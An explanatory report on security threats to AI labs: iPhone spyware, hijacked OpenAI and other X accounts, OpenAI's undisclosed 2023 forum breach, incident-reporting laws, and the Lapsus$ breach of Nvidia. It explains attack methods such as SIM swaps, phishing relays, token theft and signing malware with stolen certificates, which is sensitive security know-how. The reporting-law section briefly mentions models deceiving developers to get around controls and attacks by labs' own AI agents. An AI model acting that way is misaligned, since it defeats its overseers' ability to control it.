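Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) describes a small email campaign, discovered by the security firm Proofpoint, against AI experts at one American company. The attackers posed as users having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file containing malware.

Criminals using DarkSword or Coruna, two leaked sets of iPhone exploits, accounted for about three quarters of iVerify's detections in 2026. Coruna came from a defence contractor, and investigators have tied its spread to Peter Williams, a former L3Harris Trenchant executive who pleaded guilty to stealing and selling exploits. Company phones had 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans, and many belonged to rank-and-file workers. Apple did not warn the owners of phones infected with either tool, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence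 that an AI engineer's phone is uninfected.

In *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026), Cole says that an executive's login is not necessarily worth more than a system administrator's to a criminal who sells logins. Someone trying to steal model weights might well prefer to target the administrator.

### From a phone to a lab's systems

An attacker with full control of a phone can see what its owner sees. Encrypted apps such as Signal protect messages in transit between phones, but spyware can read them once the phone has decrypted them. A physical security key protects against only part of this access.

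| What the attacker gets | How it helps someone who wants weights | Does a physical key block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and contacts | Reveals who works on what, and helps in impersonating a colleague | No |
| Location | Shows when someone is travelling, or where to approach them | No |
| Microphone and camera | Picks up meetings and private conversations | No |
| Saved passwords | Lets the attacker try to log in as the employee | Yes, on accounts that always require the key |
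| Login codes | Gets past a second login check | Yes, if the account no longer accepts codes |
| Login tokens | Opens accounts where the employee is already logged in | Usually not |
| Private photos and secrets | Provides material for blackmail | No |

Attackers already use several of these. IBTimes UK's *Unpatched iPhones Are Being Targeted by P7 DarkSword Spyware* (2026) reports that a version of DarkSword, which researchers described in October 2026, can extract the Keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords. NetworkTigers (2026) described a phone-spyware kit, priced from around $2,000, that can get past login checks by controlling text messages. Login codes sent by text are also exposed to anyone who has broken into the phone company, as Salt Typhoon did, even if the phone has no spyware.

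Contacts from someone's phone can help an attacker impersonate them. In 2025 someone posed as Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business leaders, apparently after getting hold of the contacts on her personal phone. An attacker could try the same with a lab's support desk. Blackmail is also a concern for the labs. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

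A physical security key works because it holds a secret that never leaves it. When the employee logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge, which the key signs, usually after the employee touches the key. The signature works only for that website and that login. Spyware on the phone can steal the password, but there is no login code for it to copy. The protection fails if the website accepts a text message instead when someone claims to have lost the key. The key also does little once the employee has logged in, because the phone stores a token that keeps the account open. An attacker may be able to copy the token or use the account through the phone. A lab can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly and blocking personal phones from sensitive systems.

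An attacker with a working login still has several steps to take before reaching the weights, which are stored on servers and take up terabytes. There is normally no reason for an employee's phone to store the weights or be able to download them. The attacker would have to get from the phone into a work account or computer, find an account with permission to read the weights, and then copy them out. The attackers who breached LastPass completed the early steps of a similar attack, starting from an employee's home computer. At a lab, copying the weights out may be the hardest step, particularly if an egress limit caps how much data can leave the network in a given time. There is no publicly known case of anyone reaching a lab's weights from a hacked phone.

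Trade secrets can be much easier to steal than model weights. If a researcher explains a new training method in a meeting where someone has a hacked phone, the attacker may learn it without entering the lab's network. A security key doesn't prevent this, and the simplest defence is to keep phones out of the room.

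## The takeovers of OpenAI accounts on X, 2023 to 2024

Between June 2023 and September 2024, fraudsters took over four accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that belonged to OpenAI or its staff. They used each one to advertise $OPENAI, a cryptocurrency that did not exist. The posts were public, so these takeovers certainly happened, whereas iVerify only suspected the iPhone attacks. But OpenAI has not said whether the attackers used stolen credentials, tricked the provider, or got in some other way, which limits what anyone can conclude about the company's security.

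### Four accounts in fifteen months

The first account belonged to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. *OpenAI CTO Twitter Account Promotes Scam Crypto Token in Apparent Phishing Attack* (Young, 2023) dated the post to 1 June 2023, while Protos' *OpenAI exec's Twitter account hacked to steal crypto* put it on a Friday, which was 2 June. Both dates can be right, because Young's article appeared at 06:09 UTC on 2 June, when it was still 1 June in California.

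Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024) describes the other three takeovers most clearly. Someone hijacked the account of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in June 2024, and that of the researcher Jason Wei on Sunday 22 September. At around 7 p.m. New York time the next day, fraudulent posts appeared on @OpenAINewsroom, the company's new press account. Some users could still see them about an hour later. OpenAI said it was aware of the problem and looking into it. Hemant's *OpenAI’s newsroom account on X hacked, promotes fake crypto token* reports that the company later regained control of the account.

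Reports differ on when Wei's account was taken over. Firstpost's *Crypto scammers hack OpenAI’s account on X* (2024) dates the takeover to about June 2024, together with that of Pachocki's account. Bloomberg's date is more specific, and it fits the timing of a memo that a member of OpenAI's security staff sent employees on the Monday morning, before the press account was taken over. The memo described a recent rise in takeovers of employees' accounts and included a guide to securing them. Bloomberg learned of it from one unnamed person.

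The reports also differ on the number of takeovers. Engadget's *OpenAI's X account was hacked to promote a crypto scam* mentions three staff accounts taken over before the press account, for a total of four. heise's *Again*, a German report citing the crypto news site Cointelegraph, refers to five cases, four of which promoted $OPENAI, but it places Murati's takeover in mid-2024, a year late. The reports name only four accounts between them. A second takeover of Wei's account would explain the conflicting dates and bring the total to five, but none of these reports mentions one.

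### A fake token and a copied website

The post on Murati's account advertised "a groundbreaking token driven by artificial intelligence-based language models". It offered an airdrop, a giveaway that the makers of a new cryptocurrency use to attract users. According to Protos, the post linked to a copy of the website of ChainGPT, an unrelated AI and crypto project. The main change was an added link for visitors to connect their crypto wallets. Engadget quotes almost the same phrase about language models from the 2024 scam, so the fraudsters may have reused a script, but different people could also have copied the first post.

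For the Newsroom scam, the attackers put a copy of OpenAI's website at token-openai.com, with a large button that read "CLAIM $OPENAI". They posted that all OpenAI users could claim a share of the tokens and that holders would get access to future test versions of OpenAI's products. They switched off replies so nobody could post a warning underneath.

The explanation from heise, that the attackers wanted to empty people's wallets, fits the button better than Firstpost and Hemant's view that they were probably after login credentials. A crypto wallet holds the secret key that authorises payments. Connecting it to a website normally reveals only its address, and therefore what it contains. The website then asks the owner to approve a request, which it might describe as claiming free tokens. The owner's signature can give the attacker permission to withdraw tokens already in the wallet. Criminals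 use software called a wallet drainer to check what a wallet holds, prepare the requests and move the money. They don't need the victim's password, and no bank can reverse the payment.

Nobody has published a figure for the losses. The Newsroom account had just over 54,000 followers, while OpenAI's main account had more than three million, so a takeover of the main account could have done far more damage.

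### How attackers take over accounts

**Phishing** means tricking someone into giving up a credential, often with a fake login page. A login code does not always prevent this, because the attacker can immediately enter the victim's password and code on the real website. Microsoft described criminals who stole codes this way, got into employees' email and then changed the employees' profiles in Workday, a personnel system. It also described a group that probably used adverts or manipulated search results to send people searching for "Office 365" to a fake login page. The group then used the victims' logged-in accounts, so its activity looked like normal business.

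Fraudsters also use OpenAI's name to phish other people. In *The Idiot Files*, Coyier (2026) describes losing his X account after a stranger congratulated him on a new product from his company, CodePen, and sent him a scheduling link. The sender appeared to be a senior OpenAI employee and had a verified account with a decent number of followers. The message was easy to believe because the product was real.

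In a **SIM swap**, the attacker persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card that the attacker holds. The attacker then receives the victim's calls and text messages, including login codes and links for resetting passwords. Spyware can also capture these codes. The extortion group Lapsus$ has used SIM swaps. In January 2024, someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and falsely announced that the agency had approved Bitcoin funds. X's safety team attributed the takeover to a SIM swap, according to cryptonewz's *Microsoft India’s X Account Hacked, Crypto Scammers Impersonate ‘Roaring Kitty’*. That October, federal agents arrested a 25-year-old man from Alabama over the takeover. Prosecutors said he had been paid in Bitcoin (McGrath, 2024, *The SEC’s X account got hacked by a 25-year-old*).

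Malware on a victim's computer can copy a **login token**, which lets the attacker skip the login altogether.

**Connected apps** are outside services that users allow to act on their accounts, such as a tool for scheduling posts. A malicious app can request the same permission on a genuine X page. If the user approves, the app can post without the password. Changing the password may not remove the app, so the owner has to check the list of connected apps.

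Attackers can also trick support staff, or pretend to be support staff. In 2020, attackers deceived Twitter employees and used the company's internal tools to take over famous accounts. Firstpost mentions Apple, Elon Musk and Joe Biden among the victims. The attackers used the accounts to promise to double any Bitcoin that people sent. The account owners could have done little to prevent it. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who poses as a company's IT support and asks an employee to approve login prompts, claiming they are part of a routine password reset. The attacker then resets the password, removes the employee's phone number and login app, and registers a new device.

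Each login method blocks some of these attacks:

| How the attacker gets in | Code sent by text | Code from an app | Physical key or passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password leaked from another website | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A fake login page that passes on codes | Fails | Fails | Blocks it |
| A SIM swap | Fails | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Malware that copies a login token | Fails | Fails | Fails |
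| A malicious connected app | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tricking support staff | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A passkey works like a physical security key, but a phone or computer usually stores the secret. The table applies only to accounts with no weaker way in, such as a password reset by text message.

Attackers do target these weaker routes. In *DOJ, X hunt hackers targeting hundreds of thousands of users*, Williams (2026) reported an attempt to abuse X's password recovery that September. X disrupted it, according to a statement by the Justice Department's Todd Blanche in The Jerusalem Post's *Cyberattack targets hundreds of thousands of X users, DOJ investigates*. Microsoft (2026) found that attackers used passkeys as a pretext to deceive people, then added their own login methods to the accounts and downloaded files and email.

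### Other AI companies lost accounts too

In December 2024, attackers took over Anthropic's X account and promoted two cryptocurrencies, one of which used the name CLAUDE and was falsely presented as official. Vasileva, in *Anthropic X account was compromised to promote a crypto AI agent*, says the attackers made about $100,000. Her article gives two conflicting figures for how long the posts stayed up, 30 minutes and 11 minutes.

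This was a simpler fraud than the fake OpenAI website. The attackers promoted tokens that people could actually buy, waited for the price to rise and then sold, leaving the buyers with something almost worthless. This scheme, which traders call a rug pull, needs no wallet drainer and can make money within minutes, so regaining control of the account quickly helps less.

In 2025, hackers took over the X accounts of Kaito AI, a company with its own cryptocurrency, and its founder, Yu Hu. The company said it had "high-standard security measures" and compared the attack to other recent takeovers on X, according to digitalmoneybox's *Kaito AI and founder Yu Hu’s X social media accounts hacked*.

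In July 2026 the X accounts of SpaceX and its internet service Starlink reposted adverts for a token called SCATMAN. The adverts came from an account named Sam Catman, whose badge falsely linked it to SpaceX's AI work. *SpaceX and Starlink X Accounts Hacked in Crypto Scam* (Underhill, 2026) puts the proceeds at nearly $125,000, although the two sales it lists total about $135,000. Neither SpaceX nor X had confirmed a takeover when Underhill wrote. SpaceX had by then combined with the AI company xAI and with X itself (Hutchinson, 2026, *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*), so if the reports are right, the platform's owner lost control of its own accounts.

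Microsoft was the next company affected. Endicott (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Clippy is back in the news for a very strange reason*, that attackers had used the company's main X account to promote a cryptocurrency named after Clippy, the paperclip assistant in old versions of Office. The account has more than 13 million followers, according to WFMD's *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* (2026). Microsoft confirmed the unauthorised access and said that two posts had not come from the company, the second of which appeared to be an apology for the first.

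### What the takeovers say about OpenAI's security

It is reasonable to worry about the takeovers, because Murati and Pachocki held two of the most senior technical jobs at OpenAI, and someone careless with one account may be careless with others. The Dropbox breach of 2012, for example, began with a reused password. The takeovers also continued for more than a year after the first, so OpenAI had time to warn people before September 2024.

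In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had also tried to deceive its staff by posing as a ChatGPT user and sending them support emails, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees* (2024). Two years later, Russian pranksters convinced senior OpenAI officials that they were speaking to a Ukrainian official, according to Biddle's *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (2026).

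But X accounts are outside OpenAI's login system. X checks the password, decides how people can recover an account and stores the login records. An employer can require physical security keys and approved computers for access to its own network, but it has much less control over an employee's personal X account, which is presumably why the security team sent a guide. OpenAI had more responsibility for the Newsroom account, which was its own. Even so, the memo had gone out only that morning, and the attackers may already have had access.

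Losing an X account is also poor evidence of unusually weak security, because organisations that take security seriously have lost theirs too. Hemant notes that attackers hijacked the account of Mandiant, a well-known cybersecurity company, in January 2024.

How worrying the OpenAI takeovers are depends mostly on the attackers' method. A SIM swap would point to a mistake by a phone company, and tricking X's support staff would reveal almost nothing about OpenAI's own security. Phishing would show that an attacker could fool a particular employee, though a physical security key on the employee's work account might still have kept the attacker out. Malware would be much worse, because a program that copied an X login token from someone's computer could also have copied tokens for work accounts. The attackers may not have used the same method all four times.

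There is no public evidence that these attackers reached OpenAI's internal systems, let alone its model weights. Their use of the accounts suggests that they wanted quick money. A company login can give an attacker much more access than an X account. In the attack that began with a call from someone posing as IT support, Microsoft traced a breach across a company's cloud systems back to a compromised identity. The X takeovers are therefore a reason to check how OpenAI's staff log in at work, though the available evidence doesn't suggest that its weights were in danger.

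An X account can still be useful to a spy. It may contain private messages with colleagues, and a message from a chief scientist's real account would be more convincing than one from the invented employee who fooled Coyier. A spy would have no reason to post about cryptocurrency, so they could read the messages for months without the owner noticing.

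## The 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal forum and the late disclosure

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. Unlike the account takeovers on X, this was a breach of OpenAI's own systems. The public did not learn of it until *The New York Times* reported it on 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints that report in full.

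### What the hacker reached

Most of the public detail comes from two people who knew about the incident and spoke to the Times anonymously. They said the hacker read the forum but never got into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. If they are right, the hacker had no access to the model weights. OpenAI later confirmed that there had been an incident. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how OpenAI noticed it.

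According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker is not believed to have seen any training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The claim about algorithms is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, because an engineer can describe an algorithm in a few sentences of a forum post. The stolen information counts as trade secrets, and its value depends on which discussions the hacker read. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so staff may have been discussing a model that outsiders had not yet seen. Nobody outside the company can tell how much a competitor would have learned.

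### Why OpenAI kept quiet

At an all-hands meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in. They also informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of no link to another country's government. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

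The point about customers matches what American law mostly required at the time. State laws required companies to notify people whose personal data was stolen, but private companies had no similar general duty when they lost their own research secrets.

OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government is a weaker reason for not disclosing the break-in. The company had found no such ties, but the FBI might have known more. A private individual can also sell stolen secrets to a government. Some employees worried that if this hacker could get in, China could too.

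In fairness to OpenAI, the stakes looked smaller then. Even in July 2024, the Times wrote that there was little evidence that AI was a significant national security risk. A month earlier, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had told the paper that her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm in someone else's hands, which few people would say about the models of December 2026.

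### The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. That year he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information.

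Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had first shown the memo to a few colleagues and company leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security. Management was unhappy with him, and the personnel department gave him an official warning. Someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

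He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He called this normal practice at OpenAI at the time, and said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever a human mind can, by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider that a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation, because he had not remembered whom he had sent the document to. But he said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

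OpenAI denies this. In June, it did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims, including those about its security.

Both sides agree that he raised security with the board, but they disagree about whether he lost his job because of it. Outsiders have only his word and a spokesperson's. It counts in his favour that he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign an agreement that might have stopped him from speaking. But he also stood to gain from a reputation as the insider who had warned about security. That same June he published a long essay on the future of AI and launched a hedge fund based on its ideas. The fund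 was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's profile of him in Fortune (2025).

The dates in the two accounts also conflict. The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the forum break-in and had alluded to that break-in on the podcast. Fortune (2024) said the breach led him to send it. But Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. If she was right, the forum break-in can't be the incident he described to Patel, because he wrote the memo as an employee and that incident happened a few weeks later. Either OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023, or someone has the order of events wrong. A footnote to Patel's transcript adds only that an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Star's shortened reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI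 secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), cut the part of Bourgeois's reply about timing, so its readers would not have seen the conflict.

### What a lab would have to report today

California, New York and the European Union have since written reporting rules specifically for AI developers. An SEC rule adopted in 2023 also requires companies with publicly traded securities to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. Of these rules, only the SEC's might have required such a company to publicly announce a break-in like the one in 2023.

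| Rule | Must a lab report a repeat of the forum break-in? | Must it report a theft of weights? | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if death, injury or a catastrophe follows | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Only if death, injury or a catastrophe follows | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
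| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Probably not | Yes | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within five days |
| SEC rule, for publicly traded companies | Only if it is material to investors | Only if it is material to investors | The public, within four business days of deciding that it is material |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Hacking into a staff forum would not meet that definition, nor would stealing a lab's best model if nobody had yet been injured or killed. The bill's 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that put people in imminent danger would not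 cover these cases either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

This threshold is odd, because early warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt, and a developer might never learn that a stolen copy had contributed to an injury. The law is stricter about deception by the model itself. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

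New York used the same definition in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 version in New York State Senate records set a lower bar, requiring only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm for the kinds of incident it listed. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the 72-hour deadline among the law's advantages over California's. The 72 hours also start as soon as a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. For stolen weights, though, a shorter deadline makes little difference if most thefts would never have to be reported.

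California and New York would not normally publish an incident report. Both exempt these reports from their public records laws and plan annual summaries with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million in either state, and up to $3 million for later violations in New York.

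European rules come closest to requiring companies to report every theft of weights. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, providers of the most capable general-purpose models should report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets reporting deadlines for its signatories, including OpenAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety and security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

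A signatory to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code lists exfiltration of weights as an example of such a breach, even if no one is injured. Its definition includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so a company would have to report an intruder who opened the files but failed to get them out.

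The code is harder to apply to the forum break-in. Its definition of exfiltration includes a model's "associated assets", which it doesn't explain, and a lawyer might argue that design notes qualify. But forum posts are not normally part of a model's secure storage, and the deadline applies only if the model's involvement led to the breach. A hacker can read staff messages without accessing the model. The wording fits attacks by a lab's own AI agents much better, and the European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about those.

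American securities law differs because it is meant to inform investors. A publicly traded company must describe a material cyber incident in a public Form 8-K filing within four business days of deciding that it is material, as LexBlog explains. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company decides this itself but may not delay the decision unreasonably. The US Attorney General can allow a company to postpone the filing if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

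The SEC rule would not have applied to OpenAI in 2023, when the company was privately owned. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, will be subject to the rule once its registration takes effect. For a company that mainly sells access to its models, the theft of its best model's weights would very likely be material. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so it could more plausibly argue that the same theft was not material. Either company could more easily keep a repeat of the forum break-in private, unless the hacker had taken secrets that gave a rival a real advantage.

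In May 2025, five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw its disclosure rule. They argued that public disclosure undermines confidential reporting and that the procedure for delaying it interferes with investigations. The SEC had not withdrawn the rule by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC*. In April 2026, the same associations wrote to the SEC again in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). They asked it to scrap the rule or at least narrow it significantly, according to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026).

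Their argument has some force for stolen weights, because a public filing could alert the thief while investigators were still looking for the copy. It's a much weaker defence of what OpenAI did in 2023, since the company didn't report the break-in confidentially to law enforcement either. OpenAI could have tested its belief about the hacker by telling only the FBI.

SB 53 might also have helped Aschenbrenner if it had existed in 2024. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report certain dangers to someone with authority over them, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The danger must be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk, which can include a risk from how the developer stores a model. A memo about poorly guarded weights could therefore qualify, but a document sent to outside researchers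 for feedback would not. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

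## Extortion groups and Nvidia: the 2022 breach and the claims of 2026

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI companies use to train and run their models. Extortion groups steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim meets their demands. Lapsus$ announced the theft itself, so Nvidia could not keep it quiet, whereas OpenAI kept its own break-in out of the news for more than a year. Two other extortion groups, The Gentlemen and INC Ransom, named Nvidia as a victim in late 2026. Nvidia confirmed the 2022 breach but has not confirmed either of the new claims.

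None of these groups is known to have taken an AI lab's weights. A chip maker's secrets still matter to the labs, because the servers that hold the weights run the chip maker's firmware (software built into hardware) and drivers (programs through which an operating system controls hardware).

### Two demands in one week

Nvidia learned of the break-in on 23 February 2022. The Telegraph soon reported that the attack had "completely compromised" parts of the business, and other early reports said systems had been offline for two days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nvidia Appears to Brush Off Ransomware Attack*. Nvidia at first said little except that it was investigating an incident.

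Lapsus$ said much more, posting on a public channel on the messaging app Telegram. Some of its posts survive because the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2022) copied them in *Nvidia breached by attackers who seem shocked by hack back*. On 26 February the group wrote that it had almost one terabyte of data and would probably leak it in five parts. It offered to keep the data private if Nvidia emailed and paid a fee.

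In a message quoted by the security company Sophos, the group also demanded that Nvidia release an update removing the Lite Hash Rate limit from its 30-series graphics cards. The limit halved a card's speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia had introduced it so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Lapsus$ threatened to publish the "hw folder" if Nvidia refused. The folder apparently contained circuit diagrams, driver and firmware code, and internal documents.

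Lapsus$ said it wanted to help miners and gamers, though it is unclear what gamers would have gained. Miners had already found ways to recover 70% of the full mining speed, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*. The group was also trying to sell its own tool for bypassing the limit, which would have been worthless if Nvidia had agreed to remove the limit.

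On 1 March the group added a second condition. Nvidia had until Friday 4 March to make its graphics drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux permanently open source, or Lapsus$ would publish the complete design files for its recent chips and some still unreleased.

Nvidia confirmed the breach that same Tuesday. According to the company's statement in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, the attacker had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it. Nvidia had brought in outside experts and told law enforcement, whereas OpenAI did not tell law enforcement about its own breach a year later. Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022) also quoted Nvidia as saying it had no evidence of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

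### What the evidence supports

Much less data appeared in public than Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Data Leak Exposed Proprietary Information but Wasn’t a Russian Ransomware Attack* put the leak at 20 GB, or about 2% of a terabyte. Lapsus$ may have had the rest, but a group trying to pressure a company has an incentive to exaggerate how much it took.

| | What Lapsus$ claimed | What Nvidia's statement confirmed | What outsiders could check |
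|---|---|---|---|
| Staff credentials | Scrambled passwords for all employees | The attacker took credentials; no number given | More than 70,000 email addresses with scrambled passwords |
| Company secrets | About 1 TB, including chip designs and source code | "Some" proprietary information | About 20 GB of leaked files |
| Code-signing certificates | It published them | Nothing | Malware signed with them |
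| Retaliation by Nvidia | Nvidia encrypted one of the group's machines | Nothing | Nothing |

Have I Been Pwned, a website that lets people check whether their details have leaked, put the number of employees affected at more than 71,000, according to *Nvidia investigates ransomware claims as hackers threaten leak* (Mullick, 2026). Nvidia had only about 22,500 employees at the time, so most of the leaked accounts probably belonged to former staff, contractors or shared mailboxes.

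The passwords were hashed. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, which a computer stores so that it doesn't have to keep the password itself. An attacker can't simply unscramble a hash, but can hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches. Graphics cards are very good at this. People cracked many of the Nvidia hashes and passed the results around. Nvidia made all its employees choose new passwords, which protected their Nvidia accounts but not any other accounts where they had used the old ones.

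The claim that Nvidia hacked Lapsus$ back comes only from the group's own posts. On 26 February, Lapsus$ said that Nvidia had connected to the group's private machine and encrypted the drives, then said it had a backup. It later said that Nvidia had tried but failed. Nvidia has not responded to the claim, and ThreatDown thought it highly unlikely, partly because American law forbids victims from attacking their attackers.

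The attackers may have mistaken a routine administrative command for an attack. Many companies let a computer join their network only after its user installs software that lets the company lock or wipe it. If the attackers had enrolled their own machine to get in, Nvidia could have locked it this way. This is a guess, however, and the encryption may never have happened.

### Malware with Nvidia's signature

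The leak also put other people's computers at risk, because it included Nvidia's code-signing certificates. A code-signing certificate is a cryptographic identity by which computers recognise software as coming from a given maker. It depends on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key:

1. The maker computes a hash of the finished program, which works as a short fingerprint.
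2. The maker uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature and attaches it to the program, together with the certificate, which contains the public key.
3. The user's computer hashes the program again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If anyone has altered a single byte, the check fails.
4. The computer also checks that an organisation it trusts has vouched that the public key belongs to the maker.

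The certificate is public, since every signed program carries a copy, but the private key is secret. When news reports say that someone stole a code-signing certificate, they generally mean that the thief also has the private key and can sign anything. Whatever the thief signs will pass the check, because the check proves only that the signer had the key.

Criminals quickly began using Nvidia's stolen code-signing certificates. On 5 March, ten days after Nvidia discovered the break-in, *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) relayed a report by Lawrence Abrams of BleepingComputer, a security news site. Researchers had found Nvidia's signature on backdoors, remote-control programs and Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. The samples came from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They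 prove that people were signing malware with Nvidia's keys, but not how many computers the malware infected, and some of the uploads may have come from researchers testing the keys.

Malicious drivers were the most serious problem. A driver can run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has more power than the security software meant to stop it. Modern Windows therefore refuses to load a kernel driver without an acceptable signature. The two leaked certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it made an exception for older certificates to keep old hardware working. Blocking the certificates outright could also have disabled genuine old Nvidia drivers.

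An attacker with a stolen signing key still has to get malware onto a computer, by tricking the user or breaking in some other way, before the signature is any help. Attackers who have no stolen key can sometimes find a substitute. According to Trend Micro, another security company, The Gentlemen have abused legitimate drivers to get past security software. Such a driver carries its maker's real signature but contains a weakness that the attacker can use.

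### How Lapsus$ got into companies

Nvidia's statement did not explain how the attackers got in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) is the best guide to the group's usual methods. The board, a US government body of officials and industry experts, spoke to nearly 40 organisations and individuals, although some known victims refused to take part. It studied Lapsus$ together with several overlapping groups and did not try to attribute any attack conclusively, so its findings may not match what happened at Nvidia.

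By April 2022 Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The board received no evidence of ties to a government. The group attacked dozens of well-known companies and agencies without using novel zero-days, and most of what it needed was for sale.

The attackers bought working logins from brokers, who often got them from malware that collects saved passwords. They also advertised for logins on criminal forums and on Telegram, where Lapsus$ had tens of thousands of followers and held polls on whom to attack next. When a login required a code sent by text, they could get it by SIM swapping. If a company was hard to attack directly, they tried its phone provider or the outsourcing firms that did its support work.

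The attackers then took care to look like normal users. Some security systems raise an alarm for "impossible travel", when an account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. The attackers avoided this by connecting through servers near their targets, and sometimes through home internet addresses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pointed out that someone with a bought login can effectively operate as an insider. Unit 42 saw no malware in the networks that Lapsus$ broke into, so antivirus software had little to detect.

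Some Lapsus$ members also sent technology companies fake emergency disclosure requests, which police use when they need someone's data urgently. The members did this to collect personal information about their targets, which they could use to take over a person's accounts and look for private photos for blackmail. Researchers told the board they were tracking at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used to send such requests, including some that belonged to real police forces. The personal data used to blackmail an AI lab's staff could therefore come from another company acting in good faith.

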